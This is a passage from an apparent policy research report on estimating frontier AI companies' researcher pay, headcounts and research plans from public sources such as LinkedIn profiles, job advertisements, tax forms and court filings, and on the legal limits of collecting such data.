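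These tables also show how hard it is to value shares. The prospectus valued the stock and options that Dario Amodei received in 2025 at about $13 million. Gerut calculates that they would be worth about $330 million if the stock market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gives an expected sale price of $70 to $78 per share. At that price, based on Gerut's share counts, the company would be worth about $1.2 trillion and the award roughly $200 million.

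All three values could be right for different purposes. Accounts usually record an award at its value on the day the company grants it, so an analyst who wants the recorded cost of labor should use that value. A rival who wants to hire the researcher has to compete with the current value of the unpaid part of the award.

### Named researchers and very large offers

OpenAI's early tax forms are a rare public record of what individual researchers earned. The company began as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits must publish forms that list what they pay their leaders and best-paid employees. In April 2018, the New York Times reported from the 2016 form that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's top researcher, received more than $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow received more than $800,000, although he joined only in March. OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on salaries and benefits that year, so these two people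 received more than a third of the total. Spending averaged about $140,000 for each of the 52 people OpenAI employed in 2016, but the two large payments raised that average.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company and moved most of its staff there, so the nonprofit's later forms contain little about researchers' pay. Nobody has compiled a systematic public record of such pay. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's dataset on AI companies, which has fields for revenue, staff numbers and compute spending but none for individual or average pay.

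Websites such as Levels.fyi ask employees to report their salary, bonuses and shares separately, so they can cover pay that job advertisements and visa filings leave out. But employees choose whether to contribute, and a frontier AI company may have only a few contributors in each job. People may also value their shares at different dates, which makes a large difference when the share price is rising quickly. A website can ask for an offer letter as proof, but the people who send one may not be typical.

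Press reports are a worse guide to typical pay because only exceptional offers make the news. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told employees that only a small number of senior people were getting offers of that size, and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Neither man was a neutral source, since Altman was trying to keep his researchers and Bosworth was speaking to staff who had probably received no such offer.

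The figures in these reports often cover several years and depend on the person staying. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026 after one year. If a $1 billion package paid out evenly over five years and stopped when the person left, someone who stayed for one year would collect about $200 million. An analyst who entered $1 billion as that year's pay would overstate it by a factor of five. Such reports are good evidence that companies were competing fiercely for a few people, but poor evidence of what other researchers cost.

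### Should companies publish more?

Staff can become resentful when they learn what their colleagues earn. After a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online in 2008, the economists Card, Mas and colleagues told a random selection of University of California staff about the website and reported the results in *Inequality at Work* (2012). Staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to plan to look for other work, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. A frontier AI company has more reason to worry about this than a university does, because its rivals are eager to hire researchers who want to leave.

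Publication might also hold down pay. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023), Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson found that US state laws protecting workers who ask about their colleagues' pay lowered wages by about 2%. They argue that employers have more reason to refuse a raise when colleagues can find out about it, because giving one person a raise may then mean giving it to others. The effect was smaller in occupations where workers have little individual bargaining power. AI researchers have a lot of that power, so some may prefer secrecy as much as their employers do.

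Pay transparency can, however, reduce unfair differences in pay. Baker, Halberstam and colleagues, in *Pay Transparency and the Gender Gap* (2023), found that Canadian laws making university salaries public reduced the pay gap between men and women by 20 to 40%. Transparency would also give the public information about labor costs and the spread of pay that analysts now have to guess.

In the US, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay with each other, whether or not they belong to a union. It excludes supervisors, which may leave out the heads of research teams. California also bars employers from requiring workers to keep their own wages secret. Neither law requires companies to publish pay data, and a few conversations between colleagues don't produce reliable statistics.

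Analysts don't need pay figures for individuals and small teams, which would do most of the harm if published. For each broad type of research job, a company could publish the median total pay and the 10th and 90th percentiles. It could value shares at the grant date and leave out groups of fewer than, say, 50 people. Recruiters would learn little from this, since they already hear about competing offers from the candidates they interview. Staff might still resent earning less than the median, but they would not learn which colleagues earned more, and anyone can already look up the median base salary in OpenAI's visa filings.

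### Why companies can't simply exchange pay data

Frontier AI companies might prefer to pool their pay data privately and publish only a figure for the whole industry. Competition law makes this risky. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each knew what the others paid, each could match the others' offers without bidding higher. This could hold pay down even if the companies never agreed on what to pay.

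US courts can treat such an exchange as a violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed an employee's case to proceed against oil companies that had shared detailed salary data. British companies face similar rules. In March 2025, the UK's competition authority fined the BBC, BT, IMG and ITV more than £4 million in total for sharing information about what they paid freelance workers in sports broadcasting.

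Technology companies have particular reason to be careful about exchanging pay data. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four others over agreements not to recruit each other's employees. The companies settled, and in 2015 Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to end a lawsuit by their workers. An agreement not to recruit goes further than an exchange of data, but both can weaken competition for employees.

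For many years, US authorities said they would not normally challenge a pay survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined figures from at least five employers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total. The authorities wrote these conditions for health care, but other industries relied on them too. A survey of frontier AI companies might have failed the last condition, because a few companies employ so many of the researchers.

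The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023. New guidelines in January 2025 included a warning that exchanging pay data could be illegal even through a third party. Companies can still take part in pay surveys, but they are less certain which ones are legally safe. A company that reports its pay data to a government agency because the law requires it makes no agreement with its rivals. A regulator could therefore collect the same figures with much less legal risk, provided it didn't pass one company's data to another.

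## How well can researchers be counted from LinkedIn and other public records?

No regulator publishes how many researchers each frontier AI company employs, so outsiders have to count them. Most start with LinkedIn, a website where people post their job histories. Chan and colleagues list headcount among the measures that third parties could feasibly estimate from public sources. A rough estimate is easy to make, but it is much harder to make one accurate enough to show that a company has cut its research staff by a tenth.

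### Whom to count

Chan and colleagues exclude product and business staff, so their count leaves out a lawyer but includes someone who designs training methods. It's less clear how to count an engineer who spends half the week on ChatGPT's features and half on experiments, and LinkedIn doesn't show how that person's time is split.

They also want the count by team, such as pre-training or trust and safety, and by seniority. Team matters because the total can stay at 600 while 60 people move from safety research to pre-training. Seniority matters because AI might first take over the work that companies give to new graduates. Profiles are fairly good for judging seniority, since most people list their degrees and past jobs, but many don't mention their team.

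### Turning profiles into a headcount

The analyst begins by collecting every profile that names the company as a current employer. Some belong to people who have left, and others to people who never worked there. To estimate how many, the analyst can take a random sample of, say, 200 profiles and check each person against other public sources, such as papers, conference talks or personal websites.

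Some employees don't appear on LinkedIn at all. Analysts can estimate how many by checking LinkedIn against an independent list of staff, such as the names that companies often include in technical reports about new models. If a report names 200 current employees and the analyst finds 150 of them on LinkedIn, then about 75% of the company's staff can be found there. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and checking how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that people named in reports are as likely to have a profile as their colleagues, which may be wrong.

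The analyst then uses job titles and work histories to decide who is a researcher. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 profiles, of which 90% are genuine, so 900 belong to real employees. Coverage is 75%, so the company has 900 ÷ 0.75 = 1,200 staff. If 25% to 50% of them are researchers, the company has 300 to 600 researchers.

That range is already wide, even with the first two percentages treated as exact. If the analyst knew only that 80% to 95% of the profiles were genuine and that coverage was between 65% and 85%, the range would grow to between 235 and 731. Most of the uncertainty would still come from not knowing who is a researcher, which alone makes the top of the range twice the bottom. Uncertainty about coverage alone would make the top about 30% higher than the bottom, and uncertainty about false profiles about 20% higher. An analyst with limited time should therefore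 probably spend it on classifying people.

### Counting experts among three million consultants

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, tried to classify staff at IT consultancies to find out how many could do technical AI safety research. They looked for people who could, for example, train a small language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and work out why a training run had failed. In the summer of 2025 they screened 2,121 organizations and found 403 that offered consulting on machine learning. Together, these 403 had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn.

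Six classifiers each accepted or rejected a person as an expert. Three were keyword searches, which favored phrases such as "research scientist" and "interpretability" or excluded words such as "certificate" and "customer". The other three were AI models that read résumés, with instructions to accept people who had designed neural networks and reject people who had only used existing ones. To measure the errors, two people independently rated 585 real résumés, of which 153 belonged to experts. The best keyword search found only 41% of the experts. A statistical model that combined all six classifiers found 79% of the experts and correctly rejected 93% of the other people. Because several classifiers tend to misjudge the same résumés, the model gave matching votes less weight than it would have if the classifiers' errors were independent.

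The central estimate was 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which probably reflects the real uncertainty in searching for such rare people. The method found no experts in 126 of the 403 firms. Schons and colleagues also gave eight organizations a three-day research task, and five did well enough to earn at least a conditional recommendation, which confirms that some of the talent exists but doesn't show how much.

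As a further check, they ran the method on companies whose staff they knew something about. It found nobody at the clothing company Patagonia or the British Museum. However, they had told the model to expect almost no experts at such organizations, so those results were partly built in. The results for frontier AI companies were much worse:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | People the AI models accepted | Final estimate of experts |
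|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285 to 1,803 | 237 |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397 to 845 | 96 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | Not available (keyword searches accepted 76 to 276) | 9 |

Schons and colleagues call the Anthropic figure implausibly low. They attribute this to AI models not having read any Anthropic résumés, and to starting assumptions that they had chosen with consultancies in mind. The starting assumptions seem to have caused most of the error, because AI models did read OpenAI résumés, and the final estimate for OpenAI was still only about a quarter of the lowest number that any of them accepted.

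For a company with 1,000 to 10,000 staff, the model's starting estimate, before any résumé data, was that about 1% were experts. If that's right, someone the combined method accepts has only about a 10% chance of being an expert, because wrongly accepted non-experts outnumber the real experts. If 40% of the staff are experts, the chance is about 88%. So the method works well only if the analyst already knows roughly what share of the staff are researchers, which is what analysts of frontier AI companies are trying to find out.

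An analyst who knows the method's error rates can avoid the starting assumption. Suppose the method accepts 79% of experts, 7% of everyone else, and 36% of a company's profiles overall. The true share of experts is then (0.36 − 0.07) ÷ (0.79 − 0.07), or about 40%. But this relies on the error rates being the same everywhere, and they don't seem to be. Each of the three AI models wrongly accepted at least 2.5% of the non-experts in the hand-rated set. At that rate, each should have accepted more than 1,000 of the roughly 41,000 LinkedIn profiles of staff at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, but they accepted only 25, 93 and 281. Counting researchers at OpenAI would therefore require a hand-rated sample of OpenAI résumés.

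It would also need a broader definition. The AI models were instructed to reject people who run machine learning systems or speed up chips without designing models. Chan and colleagues would count these people as AI researchers if they worked on developing new models, and a frontier AI company needs many of them.

### Why profiles mislead

Some employees have no LinkedIn profile, and the share varies by occupation. Amazon had about 540,000 staff on LinkedIn when Schons and colleagues counted, although it employs more than 1.5 million people, many in warehouses. Researchers at frontier AI companies may not want to be easy to find, so a smaller share of them may have profiles than of salespeople, who need to be found. Suppose a company has 500 salespeople, of whom 90% have profiles, and 500 researchers, of whom 60% do. Coverage for the whole company is 75%. An analyst who found the 300 researchers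 with profiles and divided by 0.75 would estimate that the company had 400 researchers, missing a fifth of them.

False profiles cause the opposite error, sometimes a very large one. Press reports from the summer of 2025 put OpenAI's full-time staff at around 3,000, yet LinkedIn showed 6,500. At most 46% of those profiles could have belonged to full-time employees, far below the 90% in the invented example. The rest presumably belonged to contractors, former staff, people who build things with OpenAI's models, and people who falsely claimed to work there. LinkedIn also removes fake accounts in batches. In October 2022 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the number of profiles naming Apple as the employer had fallen overnight from about 577,000 to about 285,000. Apple employed about 164,000 people at the time, and layoffs did not cause the fall.

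People also update their profiles late, which matters most at companies that grow fast. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in 2023, as Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. If a company triples its staff every year and each new employee waits two months to update LinkedIn, about 17% of the staff are missing from its LinkedIn count at any moment. If the company then stops hiring, the count keeps rising for two more months. LinkedIn's own hiring statistics, according to the OECD's *LinkedIn data*, count a new job only if the person adds it in the same period that it began, so someone who starts in January and updates in April may never appear as a hire.

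Anyone counting researchers must decide whether to include contractors, who are also hard to count accurately. AI companies pay many people on temporary contracts to write or grade examples for training models. Some list the AI company as their employer, and others list the agency that pays them. If a company replaced 1,000 of these people with AI-generated examples, it would automate a substantial amount of work without changing its number of permanent staff.

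Job titles often don't distinguish researchers from other staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers alike, and so do many software and chip companies that do no AI research. LinkedIn sorts titles into about 15,000 occupations and then about 3,600 broader jobs, and treats a job as an AI job if AI skills are common among the people who do it. That works for "machine learning engineer", but it can't separate two people with the same vague title. The analyst then has to use their degrees, papers and earlier jobs, and may still misclassify a physicist who now trains models or a former academic who now manages customers.

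In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, discouraged its employees from naming it on LinkedIn. It had only about 20 employees, so an analyst could probably find them in other ways. A company of several thousand people with the same policy would be harder to count, and it would have a good reason to adopt one, since rivals use LinkedIn to find people to hire.

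Even when coverage is low, an analyst can use profile counts to measure changes in staff numbers, as long as coverage stays constant. If 75% of staff always have profiles, the number of profiles changes by the same percentage as the number of staff. But a change in coverage can be mistaken for a change in staff. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people all year, and the share with profiles falls from 80% to 70% because some employees delete theirs to avoid recruiters. The profile count drops from 800 to 700, which looks like a 12.5% cut in staff.

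Rising coverage can also hide a real cut in staff. If a company goes from 600 researchers to 540 while coverage rises from 72% to 80%, the analyst finds 432 profiles both times. Measuring coverage again for every count would solve this if companies kept publishing lists of contributors. The mass layoff notices that California publishes can confirm a large, sudden cut, but they don't help if a company stops replacing people who leave.

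### What the law allows

Repeating a count every month requires software that copies profiles automatically, a practice called scraping. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids scraping. In the best-known case on the practice, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ scraped public profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their workers might leave. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. In 2019 and again in 2022, a federal appeals court found that scraping pages anyone can view without logging in probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

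hiQ eventually lost the case, though people sometimes cite it as proof that scraping LinkedIn is legal. In November 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop scraping and delete the data. An analyst who scrapes LinkedIn probably isn't violating US anti-hacking law, but may still be in breach of contract.

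Scrapers who never agreed to a site's terms are in a stronger legal position. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled for the data vendor Bright Data against Meta, because Meta's terms didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Schons and colleagues bought full résumés from Bright Data and had AI models read about 250,000 of them. For other figures, they ran searches with a paid LinkedIn account and copied the totals by hand. LinkedIn rounds large totals, so small changes may not show up, and copying by hand can introduce errors. Schons and colleagues list Microsoft with 22,000 staff, a figure that appears to be missing a zero.

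Buying data from a vendor doesn't remove the risk, because LinkedIn can sue the vendor. Proxycurl, which sold LinkedIn data, shut down in 2025 after LinkedIn sued it. In Europe, data protection law also covers public profiles. In December 2024 the French regulator fined Kaspr €240,000, partly for collecting the contact details of LinkedIn users who had limited who could see them. An analyst who publishes only totals does much less harm than a company that sells phone numbers, but still has to collect personal data to produce the totals.

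Dependence on a vendor can also end a public data series. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used to offer free counts of AI workers at hundreds of companies, based on LinkedIn profiles processed by the vendor Revelio Labs. ETO archived the dataset on May 11, 2026, according to its *Documentation*. The last version is still available, but its workforce figures date from late 2024, when ETO stopped updating them because of changes to its data feeds.

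Even while it ran, the dataset gave only the latest workforce figure for each company, so an analyst had to save old versions to see a trend. Its rule for identifying AI workers was also strict. It started from jobs in data science or technical research, and if a job required a PhD, the person had to have one related to AI. Many researchers at frontier AI companies came from physics or mathematics, so the rule may have left some of them out. ETO described the workforce figures as incomplete and advised extreme caution with those for companies outside the US.

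### Counts from companies and the press

Epoch AI collects staff numbers for its dataset on AI companies from statements by companies and their employees and from established news outlets, not from profiles. The version that You and colleagues documented in September 2025 had 40 staff counts for seven companies. Each entry has a date and a source, and records whether the number covers the whole company, its AI division, a smaller group or contractors.

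Each number also has a confidence grade, which reflects where the number came from. "Confident" means a specific figure from an official or primary source, "likely" means a credible news report, often based on insiders, and "uncertain" means a weaker source or a vague claim. A figure graded "confident" can still be ambiguous. If a chief executive says the company has "3,000 people", that may or may not include interns, contractors or people who start next month.

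Vendors such as RocketReach and LeadIQ sell more frequent headcounts. Epoch AI doesn't use proprietary databases because it wants a free dataset whose sources anyone can check. The vendors also don't publish their methods, which is a good reason beyond cost to avoid their data. From the end of 2023, their figures for OpenAI were about twice those in the press. LinkedIn's figure of 6,500 was also about twice the press's 3,000, so the vendors may simply not have removed enough false profiles, though only they could confirm this.

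Press reports, by contrast, are reliable but rare. When Epoch AI compared companies' revenue per employee, its revenue figures were newer than its staff figures, so it assumed that staff numbers had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. That is reasonable for this comparison, but it makes the figures unsuitable for detecting signs of automation, because the assumption would hide a change in hiring. If a company grew from 2,000 people to 3,000 in six months and then stopped hiring, the same method would put it at 4,500 six months later.

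Comparing Google with its rivals is even harder. Most people at Google don't work on AI, so Epoch AI uses the headcount of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division. But for OpenAI it uses the headcount of the whole company, including support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind. Google may also have people outside DeepMind who work on AI research or products. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems, and adds that companies differ in how much work they outsource. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had 4,000 staff, including 1,500 researchers, and Google DeepMind had 5,000, including 3,500 researchers, OpenAI would have four fifths as many staff but fewer than half as many researchers.

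Official employee counts are becoming available as companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). This figure can't be used to calculate what share of the staff LinkedIn covers, because Schons and colleagues found their 2,000 profiles in August 2025 and Anthropic hired a great many people in the following year.

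An analyst could still make a proper comparison by using the start and end dates on profiles to reconstruct who claimed to work at Anthropic on September 30. Waiting a few months would improve the count, because people who update their profiles late would have appeared by then. If the analyst found 4,600 profiles for that date and a sample suggested that 85% were genuine, coverage would be 3,910 out of 5,300, or about 74%. The analyst could use that figure to correct later counts, and check it against the next official number. However, it would be an average for all staff, and coverage among researchers could be quite different.

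The date of an official count matters for other calculations too. Kabir's figure of $106,920 a month for the average Anthropic employee matches a quarterly bill of $1.7 billion divided by three months and 5,300 people, the number of staff at the end of the quarter. If Anthropic had, say, 4,500 people at the start and grew steadily, it employed 4,900 on average, and the cost per person was about 8% higher than Kabir's figure.

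### Headcount as evidence of automation

Even a perfect monthly count of researchers wouldn't show how much of the work AI was doing. Suppose a company has 600 researchers and a typical experiment takes ten months of one person's time, so the company can run 720 experiments a year. AI then takes over half of the work, and each experiment needs only five months. If the company has only enough compute for 720 experiments, it now needs 300 researchers. But each experiment is also cheaper, so the company may want to run more. With enough compute for 1,800, it would need 750 researchers. AI does the same share of the work in both cases, but headcount halves in the first and rises by a quarter in the second.

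Chan and colleagues expect people to stay valuable until AI can do the whole job. After that, a company might suddenly need far fewer of them. Headcount could therefore peak shortly before most of the jobs disappear, which would make it a poor early warning.

Chan and colleagues point out that a fall could also come from a funding cycle, the labor market or a change of strategy. LinkedIn profiles can help here because, unlike official totals, they also show where people went. If most of the 60 researchers who left the invented company joined a rival within a few months, and the company was advertising for replacements, automation would be an unlikely explanation. If they left for many different places and the company didn't try to replace them, even though its research compute was growing, automation would be more plausible, though a company that had run out of good ideas might look the same.

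Headcount is better evidence about oversight, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want companies to track it. Even without knowing why 60 researchers left, an outsider can see that only 540 remain to check what the AI systems produce.

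## What do job advertisements and released documents reveal about research plans?

Internal strategy documents show what a company's researchers are trying to achieve, which a headcount does not. They typically rank projects, set deadlines and explain why the leadership rejected other options. They may also state how much compute each team gets. This allocation is often the best guide to a company's real priorities, because chips that one team is using are unavailable to everyone else.

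Suppose the invented company with 540 researchers calls safety a top priority in public, but its internal plan gives safety teams 3% of research compute. Outsiders would have good reason to ask how the company chose that figure, though it wouldn't prove neglect, since some safety work needs people more than chips. The options the company rejected could be even more informative. If its leaders considered testing a new model for two more months and decided against it, nobody could learn that by studying the released model.

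OKRs also record whether the plan is working. A company's objective might be to have AI agents run routine experiments, and the key result might be that agents complete 70% of them without correction by the end of June. An outsider who saw this in April would know that the company valued automation and what level it was aiming for. If the July update reported 40%, the outsider would also know that the company had fallen well short.

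Objectives without key results are much less useful. In January 2024 The Verge published Google's internal goals for the year. One was to deliver "the world's most advanced, safe, and responsible AI", which is too general to distinguish Google's plans from its rivals'.

OKR scores are hard to compare between companies, even when the OKRs are complete. Google's public guidance encourages teams to set goals so ambitious that achieving 60 to 70% of them counts as success, while the same score might be a failure at a company that sets easier goals. Chan and colleagues would therefore adjust completed OKRs for difficulty. They also warn that OKRs may miss the most important research, because breakthroughs are hard to plan and can follow long periods with few visible results.

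### What Epoch AI found in job advertisements

Companies don't publish their internal objectives, but they have to tell applicants something about the work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company's job titles name specific harms because it couldn't otherwise recruit the right candidates. A company that keeps its advertisements vague to hide its plans from rivals may also leave suitable applicants unsure what the job involves.

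For Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson collected the job openings listed by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They sorted the openings by type and read the descriptions for clues about products, compute and data. They also compared the share of sales-related openings at OpenAI and Anthropic with the share a year earlier.

| Share of all openings | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
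| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research roles, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

A company can advertise more research jobs even as research makes up a smaller share of its openings, so the last row doesn't show that these companies needed fewer researchers. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, which made up 3% of its list, so the whole list had roughly 700 openings and about 50 of them were in research. If OpenAI had advertised 300 jobs a year earlier, with 12% in research, only 36 would have been research jobs, fewer than the roughly 50 on the later list.

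The research share also depends on how Epoch AI classified the jobs, and the article doesn't include the classification rules. An engineer who builds the systems that train new models does AI research under Chan and colleagues' definition, but Epoch AI might not have counted that job as research.

Individual advertisements reveal more about research plans than these percentages do. Anthropic was hiring for several teams that build environments for reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. One of these teams, Universes, builds very realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI was hiring researchers for a "Synthetic RL" team, which works on training with simulators and self-play. A rival could learn from these advertisements that both companies were investing in RL and roughly which problems they were working on, but not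 how much compute they were using or whether the methods worked.

Missing advertisements are harder to interpret. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, while the other three companies had no dedicated roles for this. Denain and Hutcheson note that the others also rely on human labeling at scale, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. They also found no chip design roles at Anthropic, which fits their description of the company as not developing its own chips. However, The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. A company can explore a project like that for months before it needs to advertise for engineers.

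### From job descriptions to a device with a camera

Denain and Hutcheson's most detailed inference is about a consumer device at OpenAI. They counted 15 job openings for the project and concluded that it was something like a portable device with a camera and a custom AI chip that could run AI models on the device. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this conclusion than for others.

| Inference | Evidence in the advertisements | Support |
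|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is developing a portable device with a camera | A camera software engineer would build imaging systems for a battery-powered portable device | Strong, because the description nearly states it outright |
| The device will run AI models itself | A research engineer would work on running models directly on the device | Moderate, because the work could fail or succeed only for small models |
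| It will contain a custom chip | The description of an operating systems job refers to custom silicon | Weak to moderate, because the chip could be for a later version |
| These features belong to one product | All the jobs appear to be part of the same hardware effort | Weak, because the effort could include several devices |
| OpenAI is moving toward manufacturing | Two hardware and operations jobs are in Singapore | Weak, because such staff may work with suppliers long before production |

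OpenAI reportedly had several devices in development. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), citing The Information, mentions a smart speaker, a smart lamp and possibly glasses. The camera and the custom chip could therefore have been for different products.

That article appeared on February 20, about two weeks before Epoch AI collected the advertisements, and it had already described the speaker's camera. The broader project was also public. OpenAI had announced in May 2025 that it was buying io Products, a hardware startup founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive (Forlini and Herrera, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*). In January 2026, an OpenAI executive said the company was on track to unveil its first device later that year (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Timeline for Its First-Ever Hardware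 Reveal*). So the advertisements supported earlier reports but didn't predict anything new about the camera.

Later reporting agrees with the best-supported inference. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (July 2026) describes a portable speaker with a rechargeable battery and a camera for understanding its surroundings. It also reports that the speaker has no screen and has parts that move on their own, which Denain and Hutcheson hadn't inferred from the advertisements. Because this is press reporting about an unreleased product, it is weaker confirmation than a device people could buy and take apart.

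Company accounts offer a firmer check on guesses about commercial plans, but they can't confirm which research projects a company favors. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied six Chinese companies in June. Z.ai's sales and marketing openings were mostly for selling to other businesses, while MiniMax's were mostly for marketing. This matches their sources of revenue. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure, and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products. The match is encouraging, but the analysts could see the revenue figures when they interpreted the advertisements.

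### How a list of openings can mislead

The number of openings is a poor guide to how many people a company will hire. Denain and Hutcheson note that a single "Research Engineer" advertisement might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. Some employers also advertise jobs that they aren't trying to fill. Bernard, in *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*, describes applicants who encountered such advertisements during a wave of layoffs and furloughs.

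Very old advertisements are especially ambiguous. On August 21, 2026, *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the job-alert service FirstIn, listed 749 openings at OpenAI. One, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that a job stays open this long because the standards are high, the pay is wrong or candidates keep refusing. But OpenAI may leave the advertisement up and hire through it repeatedly, in which case the long-running advertisement would be a sign of steady growth in safety research.

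Counting all the openings on one day also exaggerates the share of hiring that goes to jobs that take longest to fill. Suppose a company posts one research job and one sales job every day, and research jobs stay open for 20 days while sales jobs stay open for 60. On any day, the list will contain 20 research jobs and 60 sales jobs. Research will appear to be a quarter of the company's hiring when it is half.

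An analyst can avoid this by recording when each advertisement appears and disappears. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's advertisements, which it updated on November 25, 2026, according to its *Leading AI companies*. With this archive, an analyst can count new advertisements per month and compare old and new versions of a job description. The archive doesn't show whether a company filled a position or gave up on filling it, and it doesn't include xAI or Google DeepMind.

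Another count suggests that OpenAI's mix of openings changed little in the spring. The anonymous website *What frontier AI labs are actually building* put sales at 29% of OpenAI's openings in May 2026, close to Epoch AI's 28% in March. It also counted 60 hardware and chip jobs, while Epoch AI counted 43 jobs in chips (21), devices (15) and robotics (seven). The two sources use different categories, so the difference isn't good evidence of growth.

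The same website counted 58 trust and safety openings at OpenAI and concluded that they existed to satisfy government contracts and had nothing to do with the company's mission. But a count of openings can't establish a motive. To support a claim like that, an analyst would need an internal document explaining why the company created the jobs, or at least job descriptions that mention the contracts.

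Companies also have good reasons to leave some work out of their advertisements. Wu and colleagues found a ByteDance job that required expertise in Nvidia's software, strong evidence that the company was using Nvidia's chips. Another ByteDance job favored applicants who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. But the researchers found no mention of renting computing power abroad, which they describe as a loophole in export controls. The six companies may not have been doing it, or they may have preferred not to mention it in public. Advertisements may also fail to reveal a secret research project, since a company can staff it with current employees or advertise for a general "research engineer" and explain the work later.

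Advertisements might reveal changes in the kind of researcher a company wants. In Wu and colleagues' data, technical jobs at US companies required an average of 5.5 years of experience, compared with 1.6 years at Chinese companies. The gap is smaller among advertisements that state a number, because the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years. Part of the gap also reflects Chinese companies' campus recruiting. These figures come from a single day, so they can't show whether US companies have become less interested in junior staff.

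Using Anthropic's internal data, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Over the same period, AI agents took on far more work, and by August they ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers also began to put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical expertise. An outsider with an archive of job advertisements might have noticed fewer junior openings, but couldn't have compared them with the hours worked by agents. Even Anthropic's figures don't prove that agents caused the change in hiring.

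### Documents from courts and leaks

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose details that no job advertisement would include. In June 2025, a startup called iyO, which was developing an in-ear computer, sued over the name of Ive's company, io. To defend itself, OpenAI's side told the court that its first device was not an in-ear product or a wearable, and that it was at least a year from going on sale. In a February 2026 filing, OpenAI said it wouldn't ship the device before the end of February 2027.

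Such statements are more reliable than rumors because people can face penalties for lying to a court. However, OpenAI had a reason to emphasize that its device was different from iyO's and still far from release, since it wanted to show that customers wouldn't confuse the two products. It had no similar reason to describe the device's chip or AI models. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Apple's claim that the idea for the speaker was stolen. If that dispute reaches the courts, more documents may emerge.

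In 2025 the court in the US government's antitrust case against Google released a partly redacted OpenAI paper from late 2024, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy". It described a plan to begin turning ChatGPT into a "super assistant" in the first half of 2025, and argued that OpenAI's newest reasoning models were finally good enough to carry out tasks reliably. Outsiders could already see that OpenAI was working on agents, but the paper gave them a schedule and the company's view of what had made the plan possible.

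OpenAI was not a party to that case. The dispute was about competition in online search, so the lawyers had reason to look for documents about rivals, distribution and users, but little reason to ask how OpenAI divided its compute among research teams. Redactions then removed some of the remaining material. The paper was a product plan that was useful in a case about search. A reader who treated it as OpenAI's whole strategy would conclude that the company cared far more about products than research.

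Leaked documents have other biases. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic presentation for investors. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best models then available, and expected training to take about 10²⁵ operations. Few public sources have described a frontier AI company's compute plans in such detail before it trained the model. But Anthropic wrote the presentation to raise money, so it had a strong incentive to make the plan sound ambitious and achievable. An internal budget might also have listed a smaller model in case the fundraising failed. Outsiders also saw the plan only as it stood at one moment, not the later versions.

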